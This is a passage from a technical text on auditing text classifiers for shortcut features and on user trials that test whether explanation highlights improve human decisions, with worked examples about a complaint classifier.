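Crowdworkers could not use highlights on single texts to pick out the weaker of two networks trained on product reviews. This may be because a fault is a pattern across many texts. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, found such a pattern in a BERT classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia. The classifier apparently treated the words "redirect talk:", which open an automatically generated notice, as a strong sign that a comment was harmless. These notices made up just over 1% of the test comments. A developer who reads 50 random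 comments has about a 9% chance of seeing two or more of them, and a single one looks like an accident. A summary of all the comments shows the notices together.

### Switching off filters

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, use such summaries to repair CNNs of Kim's design. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on all its training texts and record which n-gram each filter kept and how high it scored.
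2. Draw a word cloud for each filter from these n-grams, with larger type for higher scores.
3. Ask several people which class the cloud suggests, and let them answer that it suggests none.
4. Compare the majority answer with the class that the filter supports in the network. If they differ, switch the filter off.
5. Freeze the filters and retrain the last layer on the original training data.

A rejected filter's class weights are set to zero and stay there during the retraining.

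Suppose that most urgent complaints in the training data came through the company's website, which adds the footer "web form". The network has learned a third filter, C, which scores 1.5 for that footer and has a weight of 1 for urgent. A customer writes "refund was paid" through the website. Filter A adds 1.1 to the urgent logit, filter C adds 1.5, and filter B adds 2.0 to the routine logit, so the probability of urgent is 0.65. Filter C's word cloud consists of "web form" and similar fragments. People answer that the cloud suggests neither class, so the developer switches the filter off, and the probability of urgent drops to 0.29 even before retraining.

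### Three experiments with crowdworkers

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained three networks for each task, each with 30 filters that were two, three or four words wide. Ten crowdworkers answered each question about a word cloud. The paper does not give the total number of workers.

The feasibility study tested whether people's opinion of a filter matches its value to the network. The researchers used small training sets so that some filters would be poor, with 500 restaurant reviews in two classes and 100 product reviews in four. Workers judged how well each filter's word cloud fitted the class it supported, and their answers gave the filter a score. The researchers then switched off ten filters at a time and measured macro F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores.

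| Filters switched off | Restaurant reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten with the highest ratings | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Ten in the middle | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten with the lowest ratings | 0.743 | 0.821 |

The ratings put the filters in the right order on both tasks. But the gain from removing the worst filters is doubtful, because it appeared on only one task and was smaller than the variation between the three networks.

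The method worked less well on LSTMs. On the restaurant reviews, removing the middle-rated units did more harm than removing the best-rated ones. An LSTM unit does not select an n-gram, so the researchers had to build its word clouds from words with extreme LRP scores, and these clouds may describe the unit badly.

The second experiment tried to reduce gender bias. One set of networks classified short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses, and another detected abusive posts. The bias measure for false positives compares the error rate over all texts with the rates for texts that mention men and texts that mention women:

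bias = |FPR − FPR(men)| + |FPR − FPR(women)|

Here FPR is the false positive rate. A second measure does the same for false negatives. Workers had instructions not to treat gendered words as a sign of either class. One annotator later applied a stricter rule and rejected every filter whose main n-grams contained a gendered word.

| Network | Filters switched off | Bias, false positives | Bias, false negatives | Macro F1 |
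|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies, crowd vote | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies, stricter rule | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive posts, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive posts, crowd vote | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abusive posts, stricter rule | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The repair removed more than half of the bias for the biographies with little loss of performance, but following the crowd's votes made the bias worse for the abusive posts. Workers had kept filters for n-grams such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and gendered. The bias may have grown because these filters gained influence after the others were removed and the last layer was retrained. The stricter rule reduced the bias slightly but lowered F1 by four points.

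In the third experiment, the networks classified texts from a different source than their training data. One task was to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The workers' votes switched off 14.3 filters on average. In the word clouds, many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as "Keith" and "Gregg", which don't help on other websites. The other task was to judge the sentiment of reviews after training on 3,000 reviews of clothing. This training data had no obvious artifacts, and workers rejected six filters. One responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appeared in positive reviews of clothes.

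| Training texts | Test texts | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts | Websites about religion | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Clothing reviews | Mixed product reviews | 0.793 | 0.797 |

Both repairs lowered scores on familiar texts and raised them on unfamiliar ones, so a developer who checked only the original test set would have rejected both. The gain on the religious websites is the best evidence that the method can improve a classifier. But neither debugging experiment compared the repair with removing the same number of filters at random, so part of the effect could come from having fewer filters.

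The experiments also don't show whether summaries work better than highlights on single texts, because choosing between two networks is a different task from judging one filter, and no one gave both kinds of explanation to people working on the same network.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applies a similar repair to a classifier built from a language model, again with biographies. The researchers judged 55 of 67 internal features irrelevant to the person's profession and switched them off, which removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. This worked as well as switching off the 55 features with the largest measured effect on gender. But the researchers knew that gender was the problem, as did the annotator with the stricter rule.

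### Auditing the complaint classifier

A developer can start an audit of the complaint classifier by running the network on a test set and computing word scores by direct tracing. For each predicted class, the developer then averages each n-gram's scores over the texts that contain it. Averages are better than sums, which put very common words at the top. Ebert and colleagues also leave out words that occur fewer than 20 times in the training data. A second attribution method is a useful check, because *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) finds that methods have their own biases towards certain words and positions.

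Names and dates need separate treatment because each one may be too rare to make the list. The developer can group them with software that recognises names, which *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) used to find actors in film reviews. For 2,000 invented complaints, the top of the list for urgent might look like this:

| Phrase or group | Complaints | Average score for urgent | First impression |
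|---|---|---|---|
| not paid | 90 | +3.0 | Good reason |
| web form | 300 | +1.5 | Template |
| Names of staff | 60 | +0.7 | Probable shortcut |
| Dates in December | 45 | +0.6 | Possible shortcut |

An average can hide a pattern that matters in only a few texts, so it also helps to cluster the texts by their highest-scoring words. Ebert and colleagues did this for 2,500 film reviews that BERT had classified as negative. In one cluster, which held 5% of the reviews, the highest-scoring words were numbers. Nearly all of these reviews contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", which reveals the review's sentiment. The cluster contained only half of the reviews with ratings, so its size would have understated the problem. Clustering by these words ignores their order, so it would miss a shortcut that depends on word order.

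The developer next tests each suspicion by editing texts. When "web form" is added to 200 routine complaints that lack it, the classifier labels 62 of them urgent. Adding "kind regards" to the same complaints changes only two labels, so the effect is not due to extra words in general. The December dates can stay, since deleting them changes the label of one complaint out of 45. Another phrase in the complaint usually gets nearly the same score from the filter.

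Ebert and colleagues ran this kind of check on the toxicity classifier. Inserting one of the ten words with the highest average scores into harmless comments raised the probability of "toxic" by 41 percentage points on average. Words chosen by their statistical association with toxic comments raised it by 31 points. Identity terms from a published list, which one might have suspected first, raised it by only 6 points.

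A pattern can be strongly associated with a label in the data without the network relying on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such patterns with a language model that proposes them as rules a program can run. A second stage edits the pattern out of each text while trying to preserve the correct label. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns associated with particular answers. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a related model, on six. One pattern raised the odds of an answer tenfold in the data, but neither model relied on it. The edits are imperfect because removing a phrase can alter other things too. In a check of 100 edited texts, 94 kept the correct label.

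The right repair depends on the fault. If the classifier relies on a footer or on names, the developer can remove the footer from all complaints or replace the names with a placeholder, then retrain the network. If the shortcut can't be removed from the text, the developer can switch off the filter that detects it, unless that filter also detects something useful. For example, if filter C responds to "still waiting" as well as "web form", switching it off would lose both.

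The developer could then retrain the last layer on a balanced sample, in which complaints with and without the footer are equally common in each class. Ravuru and Srivastava used this repair on a BERT classifier for toxic comments. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of identity group and class rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as in an earlier study that used hand-labelled groups. On the sentence pairs, however, the same repair lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points and did not make it more robust.

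Finally, the developer repeats the edits on new complaints and reports accuracy for each class, with and without the footer. Some of these complaints should come from a later period or another branch, because a repair may help only on unfamiliar texts. A new list of word scores can show whether another filter now uses the same shortcut.

A lower score for the suspicious phrase does not by itself show that the repair worked. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used 16 variants of explanation methods to try to rank hate-speech classifiers by the weight they gave to words for race, gender and religion. None of the variants identified the fairest classifier as reliably as swapping those words in a set of validation texts and measuring how much the predictions changed. The swap test also usually took less computation.

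### Do people find faults they did not suspect?

The developer in this audit noticed "web form" in a list, but people may overlook a shortcut they have no reason to expect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend an image classifier for dog breeds. Some classifiers relied on a planted visual signal, and only some participants knew that such signals were possible.

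Participants without the warning gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 3 when they saw explanations and 4 when they saw only predictions. The explanations made them less confident, but not enough to reject the classifiers. Among participants with the warning, only those who used a concept-based method rejected the classifiers, with a median rating of 2, while those who saw highlights still gave a median of 3. The concept-based method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that someone has named in advance.

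In separate tests without participants, highlights often marked the planted signal even in models that did not rely on it. An auditor who trusted the highlights would have raised false alarms, which is another reason to check suspicions by editing.

These results come from image classifiers and may not carry over to text, where a word cloud can show the shortcut words themselves. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all, but bases this on an automatic measure, not on what people noticed.

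The experiments with word clouds partly support the objection. Workers rejected filters in the newsgroup networks although nobody had told them to look for names. They only had to say which class a cloud suggested, so they could expose a fault without suspecting one. But with the biographies, most workers accepted phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", despite the instructions about gender. The annotator who looked specifically for gendered words caught more of the bias.

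Recent research has mostly automated the search or started from a known list of suspected causes, so it provides little evidence about what people notice. Wang and colleagues listed the sensitive words in advance, then compared an explanation's score for those words with how much the prediction changed when they swapped the group. For one language model, the swap changed predictions by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with the highest scores and 0.09 in the other half. They also report that such signals can help human auditors. *SAEBench* (2025) turns the repair from *Sparse Feature Circuits* into a benchmark and replaces the human judge with attribution scores. Ravuru and Srivastava's search doesn't need a list of suspected causes, but it can find only patterns that fit a simple rule. On the toxic comments, it recovered six of eight identity groups and missed "male" and "female".

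For the complaint classifier, the safest approach is to use two groups of reviewers. Clerks who know the work but not the developer's suspicions could say which class each phrase or word cloud suggests, without seeing which class the network assigns to it. Auditors could then go through the same material with a checklist of names, dates, templates and protected groups. To find out how much the reviewers miss, a colleague could give them two copies of the network, one clean and one with a secretly planted shortcut. The team could then estimate how far to trust the audit from how many reviewers find the shortcut and how many report one in the clean copy.

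## Testing whether decisions improve

Highlights can make clerks agree with a classifier more often and still lead them to make more wrong decisions. Suppose the complaint classifier is right about 80 of 100 complaints. In the advice-only condition, clerks who see the prediction without highlights follow 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. Highlights make all the advice more convincing, so clerks who see them follow 95% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice.

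| | Advice only | Advice with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Agreement with the classifier | 82% | 91% |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 81% |

With two classes, a clerk who rejects wrong advice picks the right class. If the classifier is right in a share p of cases, and people follow a share r of its right advice and w of its wrong advice, then

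accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

agreement = p × r + (1 − p) × w

The highlights correct four of the clerks' decisions but introduce five new errors. A team that measured only agreement would call this a success. With a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would raise accuracy from 86% to 88%, even though the clerks had become worse at telling right advice from wrong. Accepting every prediction would give them even higher accuracy, at 90%.

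### What to compare

A trial needs three groups of users. One decides without the classifier, one sees its predictions, and one sees its predictions with highlights. Comparing the first group with the others shows whether the tool helps at all, but only comparing the second and third shows what the highlights add. The team also computes the classifier's own accuracy on the same cases to see whether users improve on it.

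Researchers are most tempted to leave out the advice-only group, which sees the model's answer without an explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people worked on visual puzzles, 20 in each condition. Those working alone solved 24.6%. The four groups that saw an AI model's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between seeing the answer alone and seeing it with an explanation or probabilities. Without the advice-only group, the study would have seemed to show that explanations more than doubled accuracy.

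Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, ran a similar set of conditions on text. Crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or had been invented by people paid to write them. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, and shades of blue marked the ten words with the largest weights, regardless of which class they supported.

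| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Predicted class | 61.9% |
| Predicted class and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted class and highlights | 72.5% |
| Predicted class and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Participants with highlights scored 21 points higher than those who saw only the review, but the predicted class alone accounts for half of that gain. Adding one sentence about the model's accuracy helped slightly more than adding highlights. Even falsely telling participants that the model was right only 50% of the time produced better results than telling them nothing about its accuracy, because they followed the model more often. Lai and Tan did not combine highlights with a statement of accuracy, so their study cannot show whether highlights would help users who already know how accurate the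 model is. A trial should give both advice groups the same information about accuracy.

The highlights did little to help people recognise wrong advice. Participants who saw them agreed with the model 78.7% of the time. This rate and their accuracy imply that they followed about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones, and Lai and Tan found no significant difference between the two. Accuracy rose mainly because people deferred more to a model that was far better at the task than they were. People also agreed with the model more often when they saw random highlights than when they saw only the predicted class, though less often than with the real highlights. A fourth group that sees random highlights is therefore a useful addition to a trial.

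### Users, cases and wrong advice

As in a reading test, the participants should be the eventual users, and they should also work on their usual kind of case under their usual time pressure. Few studies meet these conditions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice appropriately. Twenty used crowdworkers or other laypeople, and seven simulated the AI.

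Expertise can change how people respond to advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied the advice. When GPT-4 was wrong and participants saw only its prediction, the tutors made the same mistake in 66.0% of cases and the online participants in 75.5%. But the tutors also tended to override correct advice, and over all conditions they were less accurate than the online participants. A complaints department that tested its tool on crowdworkers could therefore misjudge how often its staff would follow wrong advice or override correct advice.

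A trial also needs enough wrong advice to test for over-reliance. Papenmeier (2019), in the master's thesis *Trust in automated decision making*, tested a CNN that was 97% accurate at recognising offensive tweets. Each participant saw its predictions for only 15 tweets. Of the 30 participants who saw the predictions with the CNN's own highlights, 16 never saw an error, so the trial could not test whether they would follow wrong advice.

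A team can add more cases that the classifier gets wrong, but users who notice frequent errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Advice was wrong in 40% of cases in Cohen and colleagues' study and in 20% in Chen and colleagues' study, which also made the first five predictions correct so that participants would not lose confidence early. If a trial contains more errors than normal work, the team should measure r and w separately and put them into the accuracy formula with the classifier's real p. The result is still an estimate, since r and w may change with the error rate.

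The wrong advice should come from the classifier's real errors, such as labelling "refund was not paid twice" as urgent. If a researcher reverses correct labels instead, the highlights will not match the kind of evidence that misleads the classifier in practice.

### Measuring reliance

Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They point out that how often people agree with advice or change their answers doesn't measure appropriate reliance, because neither rate distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice. Overall accuracy is also insufficient, since it can stay the same while over-reliance rises and under-reliance falls.

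People can also give the same wrong answer as the classifier without being influenced by it. The study of tutoring shows how much this matters. Each participant used five versions of the screen, with 20 cases in each. These are the averages for all 95 people:

| Screen | Accuracy | Wrong decisions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70.5% | 52.6% |
| Predicted label | 72.3% | 70.8% |
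| Label and highlights | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Label and written reasons | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| Label, highlights and reasons | 74.9% | 77.9% |

Without advice, participants were wrong in 52.6% of the cases that GPT-4 got wrong. The label raised that figure by about 18 points, to 70.8%, so reporting 70.8% alone as the over-reliance rate would greatly exaggerate the label's influence.

Chen and colleagues found that written reasons, but not highlights, significantly increased over-reliance. Neither significantly affected accuracy, and people given any version of the advice were on average less accurate than GPT-4 alone, which was right 80% of the time.

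The result for highlights offers limited reassurance because the experiment rarely tested highlights that could make wrong advice more convincing. GPT-4 was instructed to mark passages that met the standard for effective praise, but three of its four errors on each screen were cases in which it called effective praise ineffective. Any highlights in those cases would have counted against its prediction. GPT-4 also produced the highlights on request, so they may not reflect what it used to reach its prediction.

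A two-step trial separates influence from coincidence more directly. Users decide without advice, then see the advice and may change their answer. Two measures use only the cases in which the user's first answer and the advice conflict:

relative AI reliance = (changed to the right answer) / (first answer wrong, advice right)

relative self-reliance = (kept the right answer) / (first answer right, advice wrong)

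In the example with 100 complaints, suppose that clerks would have misjudged 8 of the 20 complaints with wrong advice even without the advice. With advice only, they misjudge those 8 and 2 others, so their relative self-reliance is 10/12, or 83%. With highlights as well, they misjudge the same 8 and 7 others, so it falls to 5/12, or 42%. Among the 12 complaints that clerks would have judged correctly on their own, the advice now misleads them on 7 instead of 2. The rate of over-reliance understates this increase because it also counts the 8 complaints they would have misjudged anyway, and so rises only from 50% to 75%.

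Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used a procedure with two or more steps. But someone who commits to an answer before seeing advice may treat it differently from someone who sees it immediately. If the tool shows its prediction as soon as the complaint opens, the trial should do the same and use the group without advice to estimate how many errors clerks would make anyway.

Time is another outcome to report. In the tutoring study, adding highlights to the label increased the average time per case from 5.9 to 11.1 seconds for tutors and from 6.9 to 12.6 seconds for the others. For a clerk who handles 500 complaints a day, an extra five seconds per complaint adds up to about 40 minutes. Highlights could still be worthwhile if they saved time on long letters, but testing this would require longer cases.

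### How many decisions a trial needs

Small improvements require large trials. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies without and with highlights. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. For a rise from 80% to 85%, the formula gives

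n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 900

Decisions by the same clerk are not independent, because some clerks are more careful than others. The intraclass correlation measures how similar one person's results are compared with those of different people. If each person makes m decisions, the team has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

If each person makes 20 decisions and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the trial needs about 88 people per group, making 1,760 decisions. If each person makes 50 decisions, the trial needs fewer people per group, about 62, but more decisions, about 3,100. It needs at least about 45 people per group however many decisions each person makes.

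Over-reliance is harder to measure because it can be observed only when the classifier's advice is wrong. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, 88 people with 20 cases each make only 352 decisions on wrong advice. By the same formulas, that is enough to detect a rise in over-reliance from 50% to about 61%, but not a smaller one. The puzzle study had 20 people per group, each given ten puzzles. With the same correlation, it could reliably detect only accuracy differences of about 16 points or more, so the lack of a significant difference between its advice groups is weak evidence that the explanations had no effect.

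The calculation also ignores differences between cases. If every clerk sees the same 20 complaints, and the advice is wrong for four of them, one unusual complaint can change the trial's result. Lai and Tan reduced this problem by using 320 reviews and collecting five judgements for each.

### When people are as good as the classifier

Participants working alone did little better than guessing on the hotel reviews, so almost anything that made them follow the model would have helped. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked at eight earlier results in which explanations had improved people's performance. In all eight, the model alone did better than people with its help, so the explanations might have worked only by encouraging people to defer to the model.

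Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks in which people and the model were about equally accurate. Crowdworkers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. RoBERTa classified 84% of the reviews correctly, and LIME supplied the highlights. In pilot tests, people working alone correctly classified 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. Each condition in the main study had about 100 people. They earned a small bonus for every correct decision and an extra one if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they couldn't achieve by accepting every prediction.

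This test is stricter than comparing highlights with a prediction alone, because the comparison group also saw the model's confidence. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the prediction and its confidence, and 88% with highlights for the predicted class added. People helped by the model did better than either people or the model alone, but adding highlights made no significant difference on the beer or book reviews.

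The average combines opposite effects. On the beer reviews, highlights for the predicted class improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong, as in the example with 100 complaints. But on the book reviews, they improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the model's mistakes on the book reviews obvious and may have learned to rely on it less. Each set contained only eight wrong predictions, and all participants saw the same ones, so a few unusual reviews could explain either effect.

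The study also tested the display suggested earlier for the complaint tool, which shows counter-evidence only when the classifier is uncertain. The screen highlighted words for both classes when confidence was below about 89%, and only words for the predicted class when it was higher. Seven of the eight wrong predictions in each set fell below the threshold. Participants agreed less often with the uncertain predictions, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. One reason may be that 18 of the 25 uncertain predictions were right, so general suspicion would also have led participants to reject correct ones. Having an expert choose the highlighted phrases did not help significantly either.

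Other ways of selecting highlights may work better. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which showing users only the explanations that matched their own reasoning increased their agreement with the AI and reduced over-reliance.

### The most that an explanation can add

Before running a trial, a team can estimate how much decisions could improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, compare people with an ideal reader who knows how often each kind of text belongs to each class and always makes the best decision. Highlights give this reader no new information, because a program computes them from the text and the prediction, which the reader already has. Highlights can help real people only by drawing attention to information they would otherwise miss or misuse.

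The room for improvement is

R(text) − R(decisions)

R(text) is the ideal reader's accuracy when reading the text. R(decisions) is the best accuracy that the ideal reader could achieve by looking only at what people decided without the explanation. The actual effect of the explanation is a third quantity, which only a trial can measure:

effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

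Suppose the ideal reader could classify 95% of complaints correctly and the rest are too vague. Clerks with advice only are right 82% of the time, and without the text the ideal reader could do no better than accept their decisions. Perfect use of the text would then add 13 points, which is the most any highlights could add. If vague complaints limited the ideal reader to 84%, highlights could add at most 2 points. A trial with 900 independent decisions per group would almost certainly miss so small an effect, and the team would do better to improve the complaint form.

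Guo and colleagues applied this analysis to the studies of hotel reviews and sentiment. They also estimated the effect of each explanation on accuracy, in percentage points:

| Task and explanation | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, highlights | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Hotel reviews, similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Hotel reviews, random highlights | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews, highlights for the predicted class | +1 | 0 to 2 |
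| Beer reviews, highlights for the predicted class | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer reviews, highlights for both classes | −2 | −3 to −1 |

On the hotel reviews, the decisions people made without explanations captured only about a fifth of the useful information in the texts, so there was much room for improvement. On the sentiment tasks, most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's decisions did not already reflect. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have used this analysis to predict the disappointing results before the experiment, which is plausible, but they made the argument after the results were known.

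Random highlights produced most of the gain that real highlights did on the hotel reviews, and the two intervals overlap. Much of the effect may therefore have come from the impression that the prediction had a basis, rather than from the specific words highlighted.

The upper limits are also rough. Few texts are identical, so Guo and colleagues had to group similar ones to estimate how well an ideal reader could do. Their figures for the hotel reviews imply that an ideal reader would be nearly perfectly accurate, well above the classifier's 87%. That estimate may be too optimistic. They also say the highlights in Lai and Tan's study came from LIME, but Lai and Tan took them from the support vector machine's weights.

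A meta-analysis cited by Guo and colleagues supports the doubts about explanations. It found that providing an explanation did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions. Guo and colleagues describe it as covering 370 studies, roughly half of which included explanations.

Explanations can improve decisions on some tasks even if their average effect is zero. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw its written explanation got 72.5% right. The explanation group accepted correct advice more often (89.2% compared with 62.5%) and found the right answer more often when the advice was wrong (47.5% compared with 27.5%).

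A useful explanation should produce this pattern. But the result comes from only 20 people per group, and the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from wrong advice, which suggests a copying error. The explanations were also arguments that readers could check step by step, whereas a highlight on "not paid" gives a clerk much less to check.

### Trust is a separate result

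A trial can measure both the trust users report in a system and their reliance on it, meaning what they do with its advice. A higher trust rating does not mean better decisions. In the study of beer reviews, 70% of participants rated the AI's help as useful when it came with expert-chosen highlights that adapted to its confidence, compared with 57% when they saw only the prediction and its confidence. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

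People's confidence in their own answers can be equally misleading. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then with an AI's answer, and finally with an explanation. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% without raising confidence. The explanation barely changed accuracy (48.8%) but made people more confident.

In the thesis on offensive tweets, trust and reliance moved in opposite directions. Papenmeier asked people to classify 15 tweets, then classify them again with help from one of three systems: the CNN, a logistic regression with 76% accuracy, or a second CNN trained on reversed labels, which was nearly always wrong. Each system showed random highlights, truthful highlights or none. For the CNNs, the truthful highlights were four words per tweet chosen by L2X, a separate method that learns to pick the words most informative about a classifier's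 output. When given only these four words, the accurate CNN made the same prediction as it did from the full tweet for 97% of the tweets, compared with 74% for four random words.

The analysis covered 286 people. These are the results for the accurate CNN:

| Highlights | Trust (1 to 5) | People who saw an error | Changed a right answer to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 23 | 1 |
| Random words | 2.68 | 17 | 2 |
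| Words chosen by L2X | 2.68 | 14 | 4 |

People reported the most trust in the CNN without highlights, but those who saw its truthful highlights were the most likely to make an error by following it. The second finding rests on four people. An exact test comparing 4 of 14 with 1 of 23 gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the difference could reasonably be due to chance.

For the logistic regression, random highlights lowered the trust rating from 2.63 to 2.21, while truthful ones left it unchanged. With this classifier, people changed right answers to wrong ones in between 8% and 9% of opportunities in all three conditions. The quality of the highlights therefore affected their trust ratings more than their answers. The reversed CNN received low trust ratings in every condition, even with good highlights.

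### From other classifiers to a CNN

None of these studies tested how n-gram highlights from a one-layer CNN affect people's decisions. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of model. The thesis did use a CNN, but unlike Kim's, it had a hidden layer and its max-pooling covered only two neighbouring positions at a time. Its highlights came from a separately trained network, not from tracing scores through the filters.

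Some findings about other classifiers probably carry over to CNNs, because users do not see the architecture. People accepted more advice when it came with highlights from a linear model, or even with random highlights, and I see little reason to expect highlights from a CNN to have the opposite effect. The difficulty of the task for people may matter more than the type of classifier. Judging the urgency of a complaint is closer to recognising a negative review than to detecting a fake one, since a clerk can usually tell from the text what has gone wrong. I therefore expect highlights to add little to the accuracy of a clerk who reads the whole complaint.

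The size of the effects is less likely to carry over, because classifiers differ in the mistakes they make and the words they highlight. The support vector machine scored each word separately, so it marked isolated words. A CNN can mark a readable phrase such as "not paid", which may be more persuasive when the classifier is wrong. A CNN's errors also often involve words outside the filter's window, like "can't" before "go wrong when" or "twice" after "not paid". A clerk might notice such a word next to the mark, or might stop reading at the mark. Trials of working tools that use CNNs add evidence from real tasks, but a team that wants to know how its own clerks respond to these errors has to include such errors in its test.

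## What trials of working tools have found

Researchers have tested two tools that contain CNNs on real documents. One warns engineers about mislabelled items in car specifications, and the other helps medical researchers judge how far they can trust a clinical trial. Both show highlights together with a prediction, so the tests are better evidence about the tools as a whole than about the highlights alone.

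### Warnings about mislabelled requirements

A car maker's specification mixes binding requirements with explanations and examples. Each item's label determines what a supplier must deliver and what engineers must test, so a wrong label can be costly. Winkler and Vogelsang's tool, discussed earlier for its influence matrices, warns engineers when a label differs from its CNN's prediction and highlights the words that led to the warning.

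Winkler and Vogelsang (2018), in *Using Tools to Assist Identification of Non-Requirements in Requirements Specifications*, tested the tool with 20 students on an automotive software course in Berlin. The students corrected labels and poor phrasing in shortened versions of two real specifications, the first for windscreen wipers and the second for window lifts. One group used Excel on the first document and the tool on the second, and the other group did the reverse. This crossover design reduces the effect of differences in ability between the groups, because everyone works both ways.

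The students could work in teams of two or three, and some left before the second session. As a result, they produced seven reviews of the wiper document with the tool and seven without it, and three reviews of the window document with the tool and four without it. Winkler and Vogelsang ran no significance tests because they considered 21 reviews too few.

| | Wipers | Window lifts |
|---|---|---|
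| Items | 115 | 261 |
| Mislabelled items | 20 | 17 |
| Warnings | 24 | 70 |
| Correct warnings | 12 | 12 |
| Mislabelled items without a warning | 8 | 5 |
| Accuracy of the network | 82.6% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy of the existing labels | 82.6% | 93.5% |

The last row follows from the counts of mislabelled items. In the wiper document, the network was exactly as accurate as the labels it was checking, and half of the warnings were correct. In the window document, it was much less accurate than the labels, and only 17% of the warnings were correct, although the network's accuracy differed by just seven points between the two documents.

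On the wiper document, the correction rate for mislabelled items was 11% higher on average with the tool. Tool users took 11.2 seconds per item, compared with 16.6 for those working by hand, and four of their seven teams finished the document, compared with one of the seven teams without the tool. On the window document, tool users corrected 45% of the mislabelled items they examined, while teams working by hand corrected 61%. Tool users were also slower on this document, probably because they spent time on false warnings.

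These results suggest that poor warnings can be worse than none. But the window document also came second, was longer and had a less consistent writing style, and the experiment can't separate these influences from the quality of the warnings. The document's figure for tool users also rests on three reviews.

The absence of a warning also influenced the students. Tool users failed to correct 90% of the mislabelled items that had no warning, while students working by hand missed 62% of the same items. The tool's highlights explained its warnings, so they were of little use for these errors. But tool users introduced only about half as many new errors as students working by hand, presumably because they left items without warnings alone.

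A complaints department would face the same problem if it used its classifier to check labels that clerks had assigned. Suppose clerks mislabel 6 of 100 complaints and the network is right 80% of the time, whether or not the clerk was. It would issue about 5 correct warnings and 19 false ones. At 95% accuracy, it would issue about 6 correct warnings and 5 false ones. The team should therefore use its own complaints to measure what share of the warnings are correct, because the network's accuracy alone can be misleading.

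Only one outcome, how often students rephrased unclear requirements, was tied to the highlights. Winkler and Vogelsang expected students to rephrase more when they saw which words had misled the network. Students rephrased only 3.8% of the items they examined, and those without the tool rephrased more. The highlights may still have been informative, since the warnings could have drawn students' attention away from phrasing.

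### How RobotReviewer chooses its highlights

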